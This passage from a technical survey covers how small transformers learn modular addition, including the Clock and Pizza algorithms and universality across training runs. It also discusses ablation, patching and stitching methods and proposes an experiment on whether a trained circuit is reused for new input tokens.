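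The groups of neurons removed have to be small. Removing the whole circuit from the network of Nanda and colleagues would leave 79 of its 512 neurons, and the network would then get almost any sum wrong. The group for frequency 14 had only 44 neurons. Removing one frequency may leave every answer correct, because the other frequencies still favor the right answer, so the network's loss and the size of that frequency's wave are better measures than accuracy. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons shows how much damage to expect from removing any group of that size.

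Testing the old vocabulary can mislead if the new training contains no old sums, because weight decay shrinks the unused old embedding columns to under 1% of their length within 5,000 steps. The network then fails on the old tokens whether or not the body has changed. Testing the body itself requires saving both old tables before the new training and restoring them for the test.

Overlap between circuits is very weak evidence of reuse when it is measured in units larger than neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits that language models use for different examples of one task. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit belonged to the circuit common to the task. When they were neurons, the median was 3.9%. For one of the tasks, Boolean logic, removing the common components had hardly any effect. A one-layer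 transformer has just four heads and one MLP, so two separate addition circuits would almost inevitably share some of these components.

The same caution applies to results on fine-tuning. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that the language model GPT-2-small had mostly the same circuit components after fine-tuning on a task that required picking a larger number. An attention head examined in detail also had the same function as before, which is better evidence for reuse.

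*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) studies the closest published relative of the two-vocabulary problem. In it, one network does modular addition in two "languages", each with its own tokens for inputs and answers. The activity that represents the answers occupied nearly the same directions in both languages, with an overlap of 0.944, compared with about 0.21 for separately trained networks or random directions. Removing the directions found in one language cut accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. However, corresponding numbers did not have matching positions, which is expected when the answer tokens are also separate and the task allows many relabellings. Because the directions were removed just before the unembedding, the result shows that the languages share output directions, but not whether the same neurons produce the activity there.

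Activation patching copies activity from one run of a network into another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to setting activity to zero because it can change one property of the input and keep the others fixed. With the two vocabularies, an old-token run could compute 3 + 5 and a new-token run could compute 20 + 30. Copying all the MLP activity from the second run into the first would make the answer 50 under every hypothesis, because the unembedding would receive almost the same input as in the second run.

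Copying only the neurons of one old frequency is more informative. If the old and new tokens share a circuit, the peak of the wave at that frequency in the logits moves from 8 to 50, and the other waves stay where they were. If the new tokens use a second circuit, the old neurons carry little information about the new sum, so that wave disappears without being replaced. The answer may remain 8 in both cases, so one has to look at the wave. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem in circuits where either of two components is enough, so corrupting one of them has no visible effect.

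Copying the activity also creates a combination that no normal run contains, with one circle at 50 and the others at 8. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such interventions often produce unnatural activity, even when the model behaves as predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists further problems, including patches that work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. A good comparison is to copy the same neurons between two old-token runs, 20 + 30 and 3 + 5. That combination is just as unnatural, so if the circuit is shared, both patches should have the same effect.

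*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of inputs and measured quantity can change the result of patching. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends using several sets of inputs. Each vocabulary has only 9,409 sums, so an experimenter can test thousands of combinations instead of a few chosen examples.

A simpler version replaces only one of the inputs, so the network has to add the old token for 3 to the new token for 5. Neither kind of relearning should give correct answers to these mixed sums without training on them. A shared circuit can also fail on them, because the new tokens may sit half a turn away from the old ones on some circles. Experimenters can correct for this by rotating the new tokens by hand and testing all 32 combinations of half turns on five circles.

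### Fitting a map between the two embeddings

Model stitching connects the first part of one network to the later part of another through a small trainable layer, usually a linear map. If the combined network works, the two networks' internal activity is compatible. Here the map would turn new embedding columns into old ones.

A linear map fitted to all the tokens would not be evidence of reuse. If none of the 97 columns in the 128-dimensional space is a combination of the others, a linear map can turn them into any 97 vectors, even random ones. The map therefore has to be fitted in fewer dimensions and tested on held-out tokens. Five circles occupy ten directions, so one can fit a 10 × 10 matrix to 48 of the tokens and test it on the other 49. The map should work for the held-out tokens if the embeddings have the same frequencies and fail if the frequencies differ, because no linear map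 turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another.

A good map shows only that both tables contain the same circles, because two separate circuits could have matching circles in different directions. Under reuse, the body receives the new columns directly, so their circles have to lie in the directions that the body uses. The map should therefore be close to the identity, apart from sign changes where a circle has made a half turn.

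The objective used to train the map also affects the result. The map can be fitted so that the combined network gives correct answers, or so that the mapped activity matches the original. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) consider the first objective too forgiving and the second potentially too strict. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) shows that, under the first objective, a layer can score as more similar to a different layer than to itself, because the map produces activity unlike anything the receiving network normally gets. For two embedding tables, matching the columns directly is safer.

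A map in only one direction isn't enough either, because it can use activity that has no effect on the source network's own behaviour (Grant, 2025, *Model Alignment Search*). Grant's method finds a rotation for each network and swaps, in both directions, only the part of the activity that affects behaviour. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also requires a good map in each direction. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a random network to see how much the map learns by itself.

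A more flexible map would fit better but be less informative. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined causal abstraction, the idea that a network implements an algorithm if changing its internal states has the same effects as changing the algorithm's variables. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted non-linear maps can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such maps predicted the effect of every intervention on randomly initialised language models, which couldn't do the task. Finding "the Fourier algorithm" in a body is therefore evidence only if the map is simple.

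### The controls

Each control removes one possible explanation for good performance on the new tokens:

- Training from scratch gives the normal speed and data requirement.
- A random frozen body shows what the new tables can achieve without a trained body.
- A frozen body trained on another task shows whether any trained body would do. The task has to be chosen with care. Multiplication and a² + b² both become addition if the embedding places the residues suitably, so their bodies may contain an adder. Composing permutations of five objects, the task that Chughtai and colleagues studied, is a better choice. Its different number of tokens doesn't matter, because both tables are replaced.
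- Shuffled weights keep the sizes of the trained weights but destroy their arrangement. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses this control, shuffling within each layer, and finds that the size of the weights does not explain the benefits of pretraining.
- A new random seed shows whether the outcome depends on one particular network. A body from another seed also shows how much two addition networks resemble each other when neither came from the other.

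Truong adds a control for tests that move weights, replacing the other network's direction with a random one at the same angle from the original weights. With the random direction, the final frequencies were on average about as close to one network's as to the other's, so the size of the move alone didn't explain his result.

### A proposed experiment with two vocabularies

The proposed design below combines these tests, and its outcomes are predictions. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) applies a similar basic idea to language models. It duplicates a model's vocabulary to create a "cloned" language that is identical to the original except for its tokens.

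The test starts with a one-layer transformer at p = 97, using the settings from *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026). The layer sizes are the same as in the network of Nanda and colleagues, and the training set is again 30% of the pairs. The experimenter trains the transformer until it groks and then for another 5,000 steps, so that its frequencies can settle, then saves all the weights and records the key frequencies and the neurons that belong to each.

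The experiment would then add 97 input tokens with random columns and assign them to the residues in random order. The answers would stay in the old tokens. Training would use 470, 941 or 2,823 new-token pairs (5, 10 or 30% of the table), all from the original training split, so that the test sums are unseen in both vocabularies. The whole procedure would be repeated with at least ten original networks.

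| Run | Body | Unembedding | Training sums | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen body | Old, frozen | Old, frozen | New | Can the old circuit serve the new tokens? |
| Free body | Old, trainable | Old, trainable | New | What does ordinary training do? |
| Both vocabularies | Old, trainable | Old, trainable | Old and new | Does a second circuit last if the first stays in use? |
| Continued training | Old, trainable | Old, trainable | Old | How far does the body drift anyway? |
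| From scratch | Random, trainable | Random, trainable | New | Normal speed and data requirement |
| Old unembedding only | Random, trainable | Old, trainable | New | How much speed comes from the output table? |
| Frozen body, new output table | Old, frozen | Random, trainable | New | Comparison for the frozen controls |
| Frozen controls | Random, shuffled or trained on permutations | Random, trainable | New | What can the tables do without the old adder? |

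The random bodies and tables need weights of the same magnitude as the trained ones, or the experiment needs an extra set of runs with rescaled weights. Otherwise, a difference in weight scale could explain the result.

The next table gives the predictions for the run with a free body. The neuron tests use the groups recorded before the new tokens were added, and the old-token tests use the saved tables.

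| Measurement | One shared circuit | Old circuit rewritten | Second circuit beside the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and pairs needed | Far fewer than from scratch; 470 pairs may do | Anything up to the from-scratch figures | About the from-scratch figures |
| Change in the direction of the body's weights | About the same as in continued training | Much larger, in the old circuit's neurons | Larger, mostly in other neurons |
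| Accuracy on old sums | Near 100% | Near 1%, the level of guessing | Near 100%, then falling as idle weights decay |
| Frequencies in the new embedding and the neuron-to-logit map | The old set at both ends | Often a new set | Often a new set in the embedding, old and new in the map |
| Loss on new sums with only the old frequencies kept | Low | High if the frequencies are new | High if the frequencies are new |
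| Loss on new sums with the old frequencies removed | High | Low if the frequencies are new | Low if the frequencies are new |
| Removing one old frequency's neurons | Both vocabularies lose that wave | Old sums already fail | Only old sums lose it |
| Copying those neurons from a new sum into an old one | The wave moves to the new answer | No consistent effect | The wave disappears |
| Mixed sums, after trying all half turns | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
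| Linear map from new columns to old | Close to the identity | Fails on held-out tokens if the frequencies are new | Fails, or connects different directions |

Accuracy on old sums is the best check for whether training has rewritten the old circuit, if the experimenter measures it throughout training, before an unused circuit can decay. Removing and copying neurons are the best ways to tell a shared circuit from a second one, because they work even when both circuits use the same frequencies. The experimenter has to do both separately for each frequency, since a network that shares only some of its circles would give different results for different frequencies.

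## The same task learned from scratch several times

Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights may end up with similar circuits, even though neither can have reused the other's. A network that learns a second set of tokens could likewise build a new circuit that resembles its old one. Separate training runs therefore serve as a baseline, and a resemblance between the circuits for old and new tokens is evidence of reuse only if circuits from independent runs usually lack it.

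The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. In 2023, modular addition seemed to be a counterexample.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the counterexample in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One learned its attention weights as usual. The other had one fixed attention weight everywhere, so its attention could only add the input vectors together. Both kinds usually placed the residues on circles.

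The network with learned attention behaved like the Clock, in which the body multiplies coordinates to reach the point at the summed angle. Constant attention can't form those products, because its weights don't depend on the tokens. That network used another method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It starts from the midpoint between the two input points:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

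The midpoint lies on a line through the centre, at half the summed angle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, so the network only has to identify that line. It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle, because the two opposite directions along a line give the same angle when doubled.

Absolute values are enough to double the angle, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees approximates sin 2t.

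In the earlier example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1, the midpoint is at 205.7 degrees, 0.62 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of residue 1. The absolute values give about 53 degrees, which is still closest to residue 1.

The logit for answer c is then approximately

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Neurons that square their inputs give the square of this factor instead. On this circle, the right answer scores 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums equal 1 modulo 7. An ideal Clock would give the right answer a score of 1 in all three cases.

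A Pizza network needs other circles to handle pairs of residues that lie nearly opposite each other on one circle. In the network that Zhong and colleagues examined, each of the three main circles had a companion circle in the embedding at twice the frequency, which places nearly opposite residues close together. The companions had little effect on the final answers and gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own, so a frequency can be prominent in the embedding without being important to the computation.

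### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. One, gradient symmetricity, is the cosine similarity between a logit's responses to small changes in each of the two input vectors, averaged over 100 random choices of inputs and answer. In the Pizza, the logit depends only on the sum of the vectors, so the two responses are the same. In the Clock, the response to a change in one vector depends on the other vector.

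Distance irrelevance is how much the correct answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by how much it varies over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference almost determines the logit and near 1 if the difference hardly matters. Typical values are 0 to 0.4 for the Pizza algorithm and 0.4 to 1 for the Clock algorithm.

| Measurement | Learned attention (Clock) | Constant attention (Pizza) |
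|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embedding | 100% | 91.4% |

When the embedding was reduced to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention was a mixture of learned and constant weights. Networks with little learned attention tended to become Pizzas and those with a lot tended to become Clocks, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to become Clocks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width makes the linear layers more capable but helps attention less, because an attention weight is still a single number. Some networks may also be hybrids, in which some circles work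 as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

Only 34% of their one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed their test for circular embeddings. The others had embeddings that looked like lines or more complicated curves. However, the test may reject some ordinary Fourier networks, because it requires each of the first four principal components (the directions in which the embedding columns vary most) to follow a single wave. If several circles have similar sizes, one component can mix waves from different circles.

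A similar problem appears in 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, a public set of training runs with saved checkpoints. One of its networks has four clean circles, but a plot of the first two components, which capture only 30% of the variance, shows none of them. So it is unclear how many of Zhong and colleagues' networks used a different algorithm.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one method

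Work from 2025 argues that the two methods are the same. It starts from the pre-activation of a neuron, the weighted sum that the neuron receives before ReLU. In the first MLP layer, this is usually close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* fitted this formula to networks of several architectures and depths. In many of them, replacing the first-layer neurons with the fitted waves did not lower accuracy.

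The shifts φ and ψ determine the geometry of the pre-activations. If they are equal in every neuron, the neurons of one frequency respond only to the sum of the two input points, and their pre-activations form a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If they are unrelated, the neurons keep separate information about a and b, and the pre-activations form a torus in four dimensions, so neither case gives the Clock's circle.

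*On the geometry and topology of representations* applied this analysis to a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the pre-activations of one frequency's neurons, and the points formed nearly identical discs. The paper also recorded which input pair activated each neuron most in newly trained networks, 703 for each of four architectures according to its appendix.

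With learned or constant attention, these pairs were mostly close to a = b, as expected if the shifts are equal. The distance between the distributions for the two kinds of attention was 0.024, where 0 means identical. A network that adds the embeddings was farther from both, at 0.097 and 0.124. All three differences were statistically significant. A network that received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together learned a torus.

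The claims became stronger over the year. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* accepted that Clock and Pizza circuits might be very different at a low level and proposed only that they share an outline. The outline resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, a number that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10 modulo 91. In the network, the frequencies take the place of the remainders, and each frequency narrows the answer to residues that are neighbours on its circle.

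In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a conference abstract from the same year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues report that both architectures have Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like products in later layers and the logits. They conclude that universality is restored for this task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* states that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

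There is strong evidence that both kinds of attention lead to similar geometry in the first MLP layer, but weaker evidence that the circuits are identical throughout the network. Distance irrelevance, which is measured on the logits, differs widely between the two networks (0.85 and 0.17), even if both start from a disc.

Nanda and colleagues' finding that neurons are close to second-degree polynomials is also in some tension with the 2025 account. But they fitted the neurons' outputs, and ReLU can turn a sum of two waves into a product, so both fits could be right. The two attention heads that formed products in their network are harder to reconcile with the 2025 account, because they did so before the MLP.

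How universal the learned circuits are depends on what counts as the same circuit. The researchers put the disc and the torus in one family because a disc is a flattened torus, but the architecture still affects which of the two a network learns. For tests of reuse, it seems safest to treat Clock and Pizza as two ends of a range and to compare only networks with the same attention and width.

### Other groups and a disputed explanation

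Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four random seeds for each. They explain the results with representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a separate representation.

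In their account, the embedding supplies the matrices for a and b, the MLP multiplies them, and the unembedding compares the product with each possible answer. In every group and both architectures, the representations a network learned explained 93% to 100% of the variance in its input and output weights.

Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the 120 permutations of five objects, changing only the random seed. The networks differed in which representations they learned, how many they learned and in what order. Most learned two, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer than networks without attention, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share an algorithm but each implements it with somewhat arbitrary parts.

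Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, dispute the algorithm itself. They trained the same architecture on permutations of five and six objects and found that the neurons respond to cosets, such as the set of all permutations that put a particular object first. A neuron gets one number that depends only on the coset of the first permutation and another that depends only on the coset of the second. The two numbers cancel when the combined permutation belongs to a particular coset, so the neuron can be active only when it doesn't. For five objects, 25 such tests, one for each combination of object and position, can identify any permutation.

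More than 99.2% of the neurons in Stander and colleagues' 228 networks showed at least some concentration on cosets. Removing the remaining neurons did not change accuracy in 126 of the 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks store or multiply representation matrices, except for the one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is even or odd. They argue that most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits a coset-based explanation equally well. For example, a network that only counted shared cosets would also produce logits that match the predictions of matrix multiplication.

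Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) partly reconcile the two accounts in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that the representation matrices do appear in the weights, but only permute a small set of learned vectors. Permuting such a set is equivalent to permuting cosets, which explains why both descriptions seemed to fit.

Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove lower bounds on accuracy. For 45% of their networks on five objects, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy, three times faster than trying every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. But they couldn't guarantee 95% accuracy for the other networks, so the new explanation may be incomplete too.

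The dispute matters for judging whether two circuits are the same. Researchers examined the same architecture on the same task, saw many of the same patterns in the weights and still inferred different algorithms. A pattern that two networks share may therefore fit more than one computation. The dispute does not apply directly to addition modulo a prime, because a group of prime size has no useful cosets.

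### Where the frequencies come from

For a prime modulus, a network is equally likely to learn any frequency before training starts, because relabelling the residues can turn any frequency into any other and the labelling makes no difference to an untrained network. With a composite modulus, relabelling can't turn every frequency into every other. At modulus 66, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* found that all architectures favoured frequencies related to the factors of 66. With such a preference, independent networks would share frequencies more often than if all frequencies were equally likely, so a prime modulus gives a cleaner test of reuse.

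The random starting weights largely determine which frequencies a network learns. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that a frequency is more likely to survive training if it starts out strong and has a large initial gradient. Similarly, in the theory of He and colleagues, when all frequencies start out equally strong in a single neuron, their random phases determine which one comes to dominate.

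The number of frequencies also depends on the set-up. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all the available frequencies, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, but adding an embedding reduces them to a handful, for unknown reasons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed the learning rule at p = 31, and the network came to depend on more frequencies but still used the Fourier algorithm.

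Even training runs with the same starting weights may learn different sets of frequencies. 575-lab trained a one-layer transformer at p = 113 twice, with identical settings, seed and training pairs. One run ended with four frequencies, 21, 26, 34 and 44, and answered every held-out pair correctly. The other also had frequency 6 and ended at 99.84% accuracy, or about 14 errors. 575-lab attributes the difference to tiny rounding errors on the graphics processor, which can add numbers in a different order each time. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two runs and no direct test of the cause.

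The two runs were still far more alike than independent runs would be. All four frequencies from the first run appeared in the second, which would happen only about once in 73,000 cases if the two sets were random. Frequency 6 also grew in the first run, reaching 2.8% of the embedding's variance by epoch 9,000 before shrinking to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. The starting weights and training pairs probably determined most of the result, except whether frequency 6 would last, so a rerun with the same seed is a poor control for reuse.

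The frequencies took time to settle, as they did in Truong's networks. In the four-frequency run, the first clean circle had formed by epoch 4,100 and the last by epoch 10,300, shortly after test accuracy passed 90%. The frequencies then kept changing until about epoch 15,000.

### What a match between runs can show

The general algorithm and the geometry are normally similar between runs. A network trained from scratch would probably have circles, single-frequency neurons and a disc, so finding them again after a network learns new tokens is not evidence of reuse. A large difference would be more informative. For example, if distance irrelevance fell from 0.85 to 0.17 after the change of tokens, the network would probably be adding in a different way, even if it used the same frequencies.

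The same algorithm can use different key frequencies. The networks trained by Nanda and colleagues and by 575-lab have the same layer sizes and modulus but share no key frequencies. Independent runs are therefore unlikely to match on every frequency, and a complete match suggests that the body or the old unembedding carried over.

Researchers cannot match neurons by number across independently trained networks, because the order of neurons in the MLP is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their weights leaves the network's answers unchanged, so neuron 40 in one network need not correspond to neuron 40 in another. Researchers can instead compare groups, such as all the neurons at one frequency. When a trained network continues training on new tokens, however, each neuron keeps its position, so researchers can compare individual neurons before and after.

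## A trained network frozen and given new embeddings

Furuta and colleagues reported the closest published test of an old body with new embeddings in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. They trained a network on one modular operation until it grokked, froze its body, replaced both embedding tables with random ones, and trained only the tables. A network with a body trained on addition or multiplication could then learn many operations, some of them from less data than a fresh network needs, but one with a body trained on subtraction could not even relearn subtraction.

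### The set-up

Furuta and colleagues used modulus 97 and a one-layer transformer the same size as the one Nanda and colleagues analysed. Unless they state otherwise, they trained on 30% of the pairs for up to 300,000 steps and averaged the results over three random seeds.

Their network takes a, an operation token, and b as input, and gives its answer at the position of b. It has no position vectors, so its body can tell the two numbers apart only because b comes last. Hampton and colleagues did use position vectors, and note that these distinguish (a, b) from (b, a) in their networks, including for subtraction.

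In the frozen-body runs, which Furuta and colleagues call "pre-grokked Transformer", training changes only the embedding and unembedding, about 25,000 numbers in all. In the mirror runs, they freeze a trained embedding and train a new body and unembedding. Both kinds of run train a new unembedding, so the answer tokens are new in both, and a frozen body may work correctly under any of the relabellings derived earlier.

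### Addition, multiplication and subtraction

The table shows what happened when the body came from one elementary operation and the new tables had to learn another.

| Frozen body | New task: addition | New task: multiplication | New task: subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Plotted, not discussed | Faster than from scratch | Fails |
| Multiplication | Faster than from scratch | Plotted, not discussed | Fails |
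| Subtraction | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The case closest to a change of tokens is a frozen network trained on addition and given new embedding tables for addition. Furuta and colleagues do not comment on this case, but it probably succeeded, because it is not among the combinations they list as failures.

The addition body helped the network learn multiplication, and the multiplication body helped it learn addition. This fits the idea that both bodies add angles, with multiplication placing the residues by discrete logarithm. With the subtraction body and the same number of trainable values around it, the network learned neither addition nor multiplication, so training new tables around an arbitrary trained body isn't enough.

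The frozen subtraction network's failure to learn subtraction again with new embeddings is harder to interpret. A copy of the original tables would have worked, so the network had enough capacity. The result is therefore evidence about training, and very weak evidence about whether the old circuit could work with new tokens.

Furuta and colleagues suggest that addition and subtraction networks learn quite different algorithms. This might explain why neither body works for the other task, but it doesn't explain the failure to transfer from subtraction to subtraction, where the required algorithm is the same. They also trained single networks on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, with one pair of tables for all three. Those networks learned every task, but they needed more than 30% of the pairs to train on. So one body can add and subtract with the same embedding if it learns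 both from the start.

Another measurement in the paper may be more relevant. Furuta and colleagues split the logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a remainder that no frequency accounts for. Keeping only the key frequencies halved the loss in an addition network, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁸. Doing the same in a subtraction network raised the loss from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.71. Restoring the other frequencies lowered it only to 0.56, while restoring the remainder lowered it to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶.

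A subtraction network therefore depends on something besides a few clean circles, and new embedding tables may have to reproduce that too. This could make the right tables hard to find, but nobody seems to have tested it. One test would be to start the new tables at the old values plus random noise, and increase the noise until training fails.

### How much data the frozen networks needed

For harder operations, Furuta and colleagues report the smallest share of the pairs at which the network generalised. They tried shares from 30% to 90% in steps of ten points. "None" means that none of these shares was enough.

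| Operation | From scratch | Addition body | Multiplication body | Subtraction body | Addition embedding | Multiplication embedding | Subtraction embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | 70% | 30% | None | 40% |
| 2a − b | 40% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 30% | None | 30% |
| 2a + 3b | 40% | 30% | 30% | None | 30% | None | 40% |
| 2a − 3b | 40% | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% | None | 40% |
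| ab + b | 50% | 30% | 30% | 70% | None | 40% | None |
| ab − b | 50% | 40% | 30% | 70% | None | 40% | None |
| (a + b)² | 30% | 30% | 30% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| (a − b)² | 30% | None | None | 80% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| (a + b)² + a + b | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% | None | 30% |
| a² + ab + b² | 80% | None | None | None | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| a² − b | 40% | 30% | 30% | 90% | 40% | None | 60% |
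| a² − b² | 30% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| (a + b)³ | 30% | None | None | None | 30% | None | 60% |
| (a − b)³ | 50% | None | None | None | 40% | None | 60% |
| a³ + ab | 90% | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| a³ + ab² + b | None | None | None | None | None | None | None |

In each of the first six rows, the addition and multiplication bodies reduced the amount of data needed, and the subtraction body increased it. For 2a + b, training on 30% of the pairs was enough with a frozen addition body, while a network trained from scratch got only 3.1% of the unseen pairs right after training on 30%, and 9.0% after training on 40%.

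For 2a ± b and 2a ± 3b, Furuta and colleagues highlight and plot the runs with the frozen addition embedding. The frozen addition body did equally well, but that result appears only in their summary table. Of the two, only the frozen embedding leaves the network free to build a new circuit for 2a + b.

### How an addition body can compute 2a + b

The success on 2a + b can't be plain reuse of a symmetric adder, for the reason given earlier. In this network, though, the body isn't symmetric. What the MLP receives at the last position is

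x(b) + Σₕ Vₕ [αₐ x(a) + αₒ x(o) + α_b x(b)],

where x is the embedding column of a token, o is the operation token, Vₕ is the matrix that attention head h applies, and the α's are that head's attention weights. The column for b enters twice, directly and through the heads. The column for a enters only through the heads.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the attention weights are constant. The body then applies one matrix, A, to the first number and a different matrix, B, to the second. If e(r) is the old column for residue r, the old adder will compute 2a + b when every new column n(r) satisfies

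A n(r) = A e(2r) and B n(r) = B e(r).

The MLP then receives the first number as 2a and the second as b. If the MLP uses ten directions, as it would with five circles, these two conditions give 20 linear equations for the 128 numbers in each column. The equations have a solution unless the two matrices read nearly the same directions. On this account, the network still uses the old adder, and each new column holds two values, one for each position.

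This derivation is not from the paper, and it doesn't explain why the addition body learned 2a − b from 30% of the pairs but could not learn a − b. Subtraction needs A n(r) = A e(r) and B n(r) = B e(−r), which is the same number and kind of equations as 2a − b needs. Either the simplification leaves out something important or training finds some solutions far more easily than others. Weight decay shrinks any weights that act on directions the old embedding didn't use, so a trained body may respond to far fewer than 128 directions. That would make solutions rarer, but it would not explain why a − b is harder than 2a − b.

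### The same task under two names

With three seeds per setting, some of the entries in the table may be due to chance. We can check this by comparing the paper's results for operations that are the same task with the tokens renamed. For example, replacing a with −a and b with −b turns a² + b into a² − b. The tokens carry no information about their values, so the two tasks are equivalent for an untrained network. But Furuta and colleagues report that their networks generalised on a² + b from 30% of the pairs and reached only 9.5% on a² − b. This difference must be due to chance, for example in the starting weights or the choice of training pairs.

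The addition and multiplication bodies probably give no real benefit on a² − b. They seem to reduce the requirement from 40% to 30%, but the equivalent task needed only 30% from scratch.

The same renaming turns ab + b into ab − b. The rows for these two expressions agree except for the addition body, which needed 30% for one and 40% for the other, so a ten-point difference is evidently within the noise.

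In a third, less obvious pair, adding 73 to every input and 24 to every answer modulo 97 turns (a + b)² into (a + b)² + a + b. With both tables new, the two tasks should be equally hard for a frozen body, and they were for multiplication bodies. But the subtraction body needed 90% of the input pairs for one task and 30% for the other. The difference comes from either chance or how well the starting columns happened to suit the body, and in both cases we can learn little from a single result for a subtraction body.

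The improvements in the first six rows are more trustworthy because all 12 go in the same direction. But some are only ten points, and the rows are not independent, since ab + b and ab − b are the same task.

### What an adder can and cannot do with new tables

Furuta and colleagues are largely right to conclude that trained parts don't help with higher-degree polynomials and often prevent learning. The table has nine such operations that a network can learn from scratch, and with a frozen body the network never generalised in 14 of the 27 combinations for them. But five of the nine need only 30% of the data from scratch, the smallest share in the table, so the table couldn't show any saving for them.

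The failures are more informative than the lack of savings. If the new embedding could give each number one value in the first position and another in the second, as in the derivation above, an adder could compute any sum of a function of a and a function of b. With discrete logarithms, it could also compute a product of two such functions, except where a factor is zero. Eight operations in the table have one of these forms: the first six, including ab + b, which equals (a + 1)b, as well as a² − b and a² − b². Both the addition body and the multiplication body learned all eight.

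The operations a² + ab + b², a³ + ab and a³ + ab² + b have neither form. Both bodies failed on all three at every share of the data, although a network trained from scratch could learn two of them.

Powers of a + b test the output side, because once the body has computed a + b, the new unembedding only has to group the sums that share an answer. This is easy for squares. The sums s and −s have the same square and the same cosine on every circle, so an unembedding that ignores the sines gives them the same answer. But modulo 97, every nonzero cube has three roots. For example, 1, 35 and 61 all have the cube 1, but they generally share neither a sine nor a cosine on any circle. The unembedding can only take weighted sums of the sines and cosines, and with a handful of frequencies it has no simple way to give all three roots the same answer.

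The frozen addition and multiplication bodies both learned (a + b)² from 30% of the pairs, but neither ever learned (a + b)³. Networks trained from scratch needed only 30% of the pairs to learn either power. Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch on powers of a + b have a few frequencies in the embedding, like addition networks, but many more in the neuron-to-logit map, which a frozen addition body can't gain.

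Operations on a − b remain the exception. The addition and multiplication bodies failed on a − b, (a − b)² and (a − b)³, although a − b is the sum of a and −b. Strict symmetry in the adder would explain these failures, but a strictly symmetric adder could not have learned 2a + b either. Such an adder would fail on (a − b)² because every pair of equal residues has to give 0, while doubling the 97 positions on a circle gives all 97 positions again, so the unembedding would have to output 0 everywhere.

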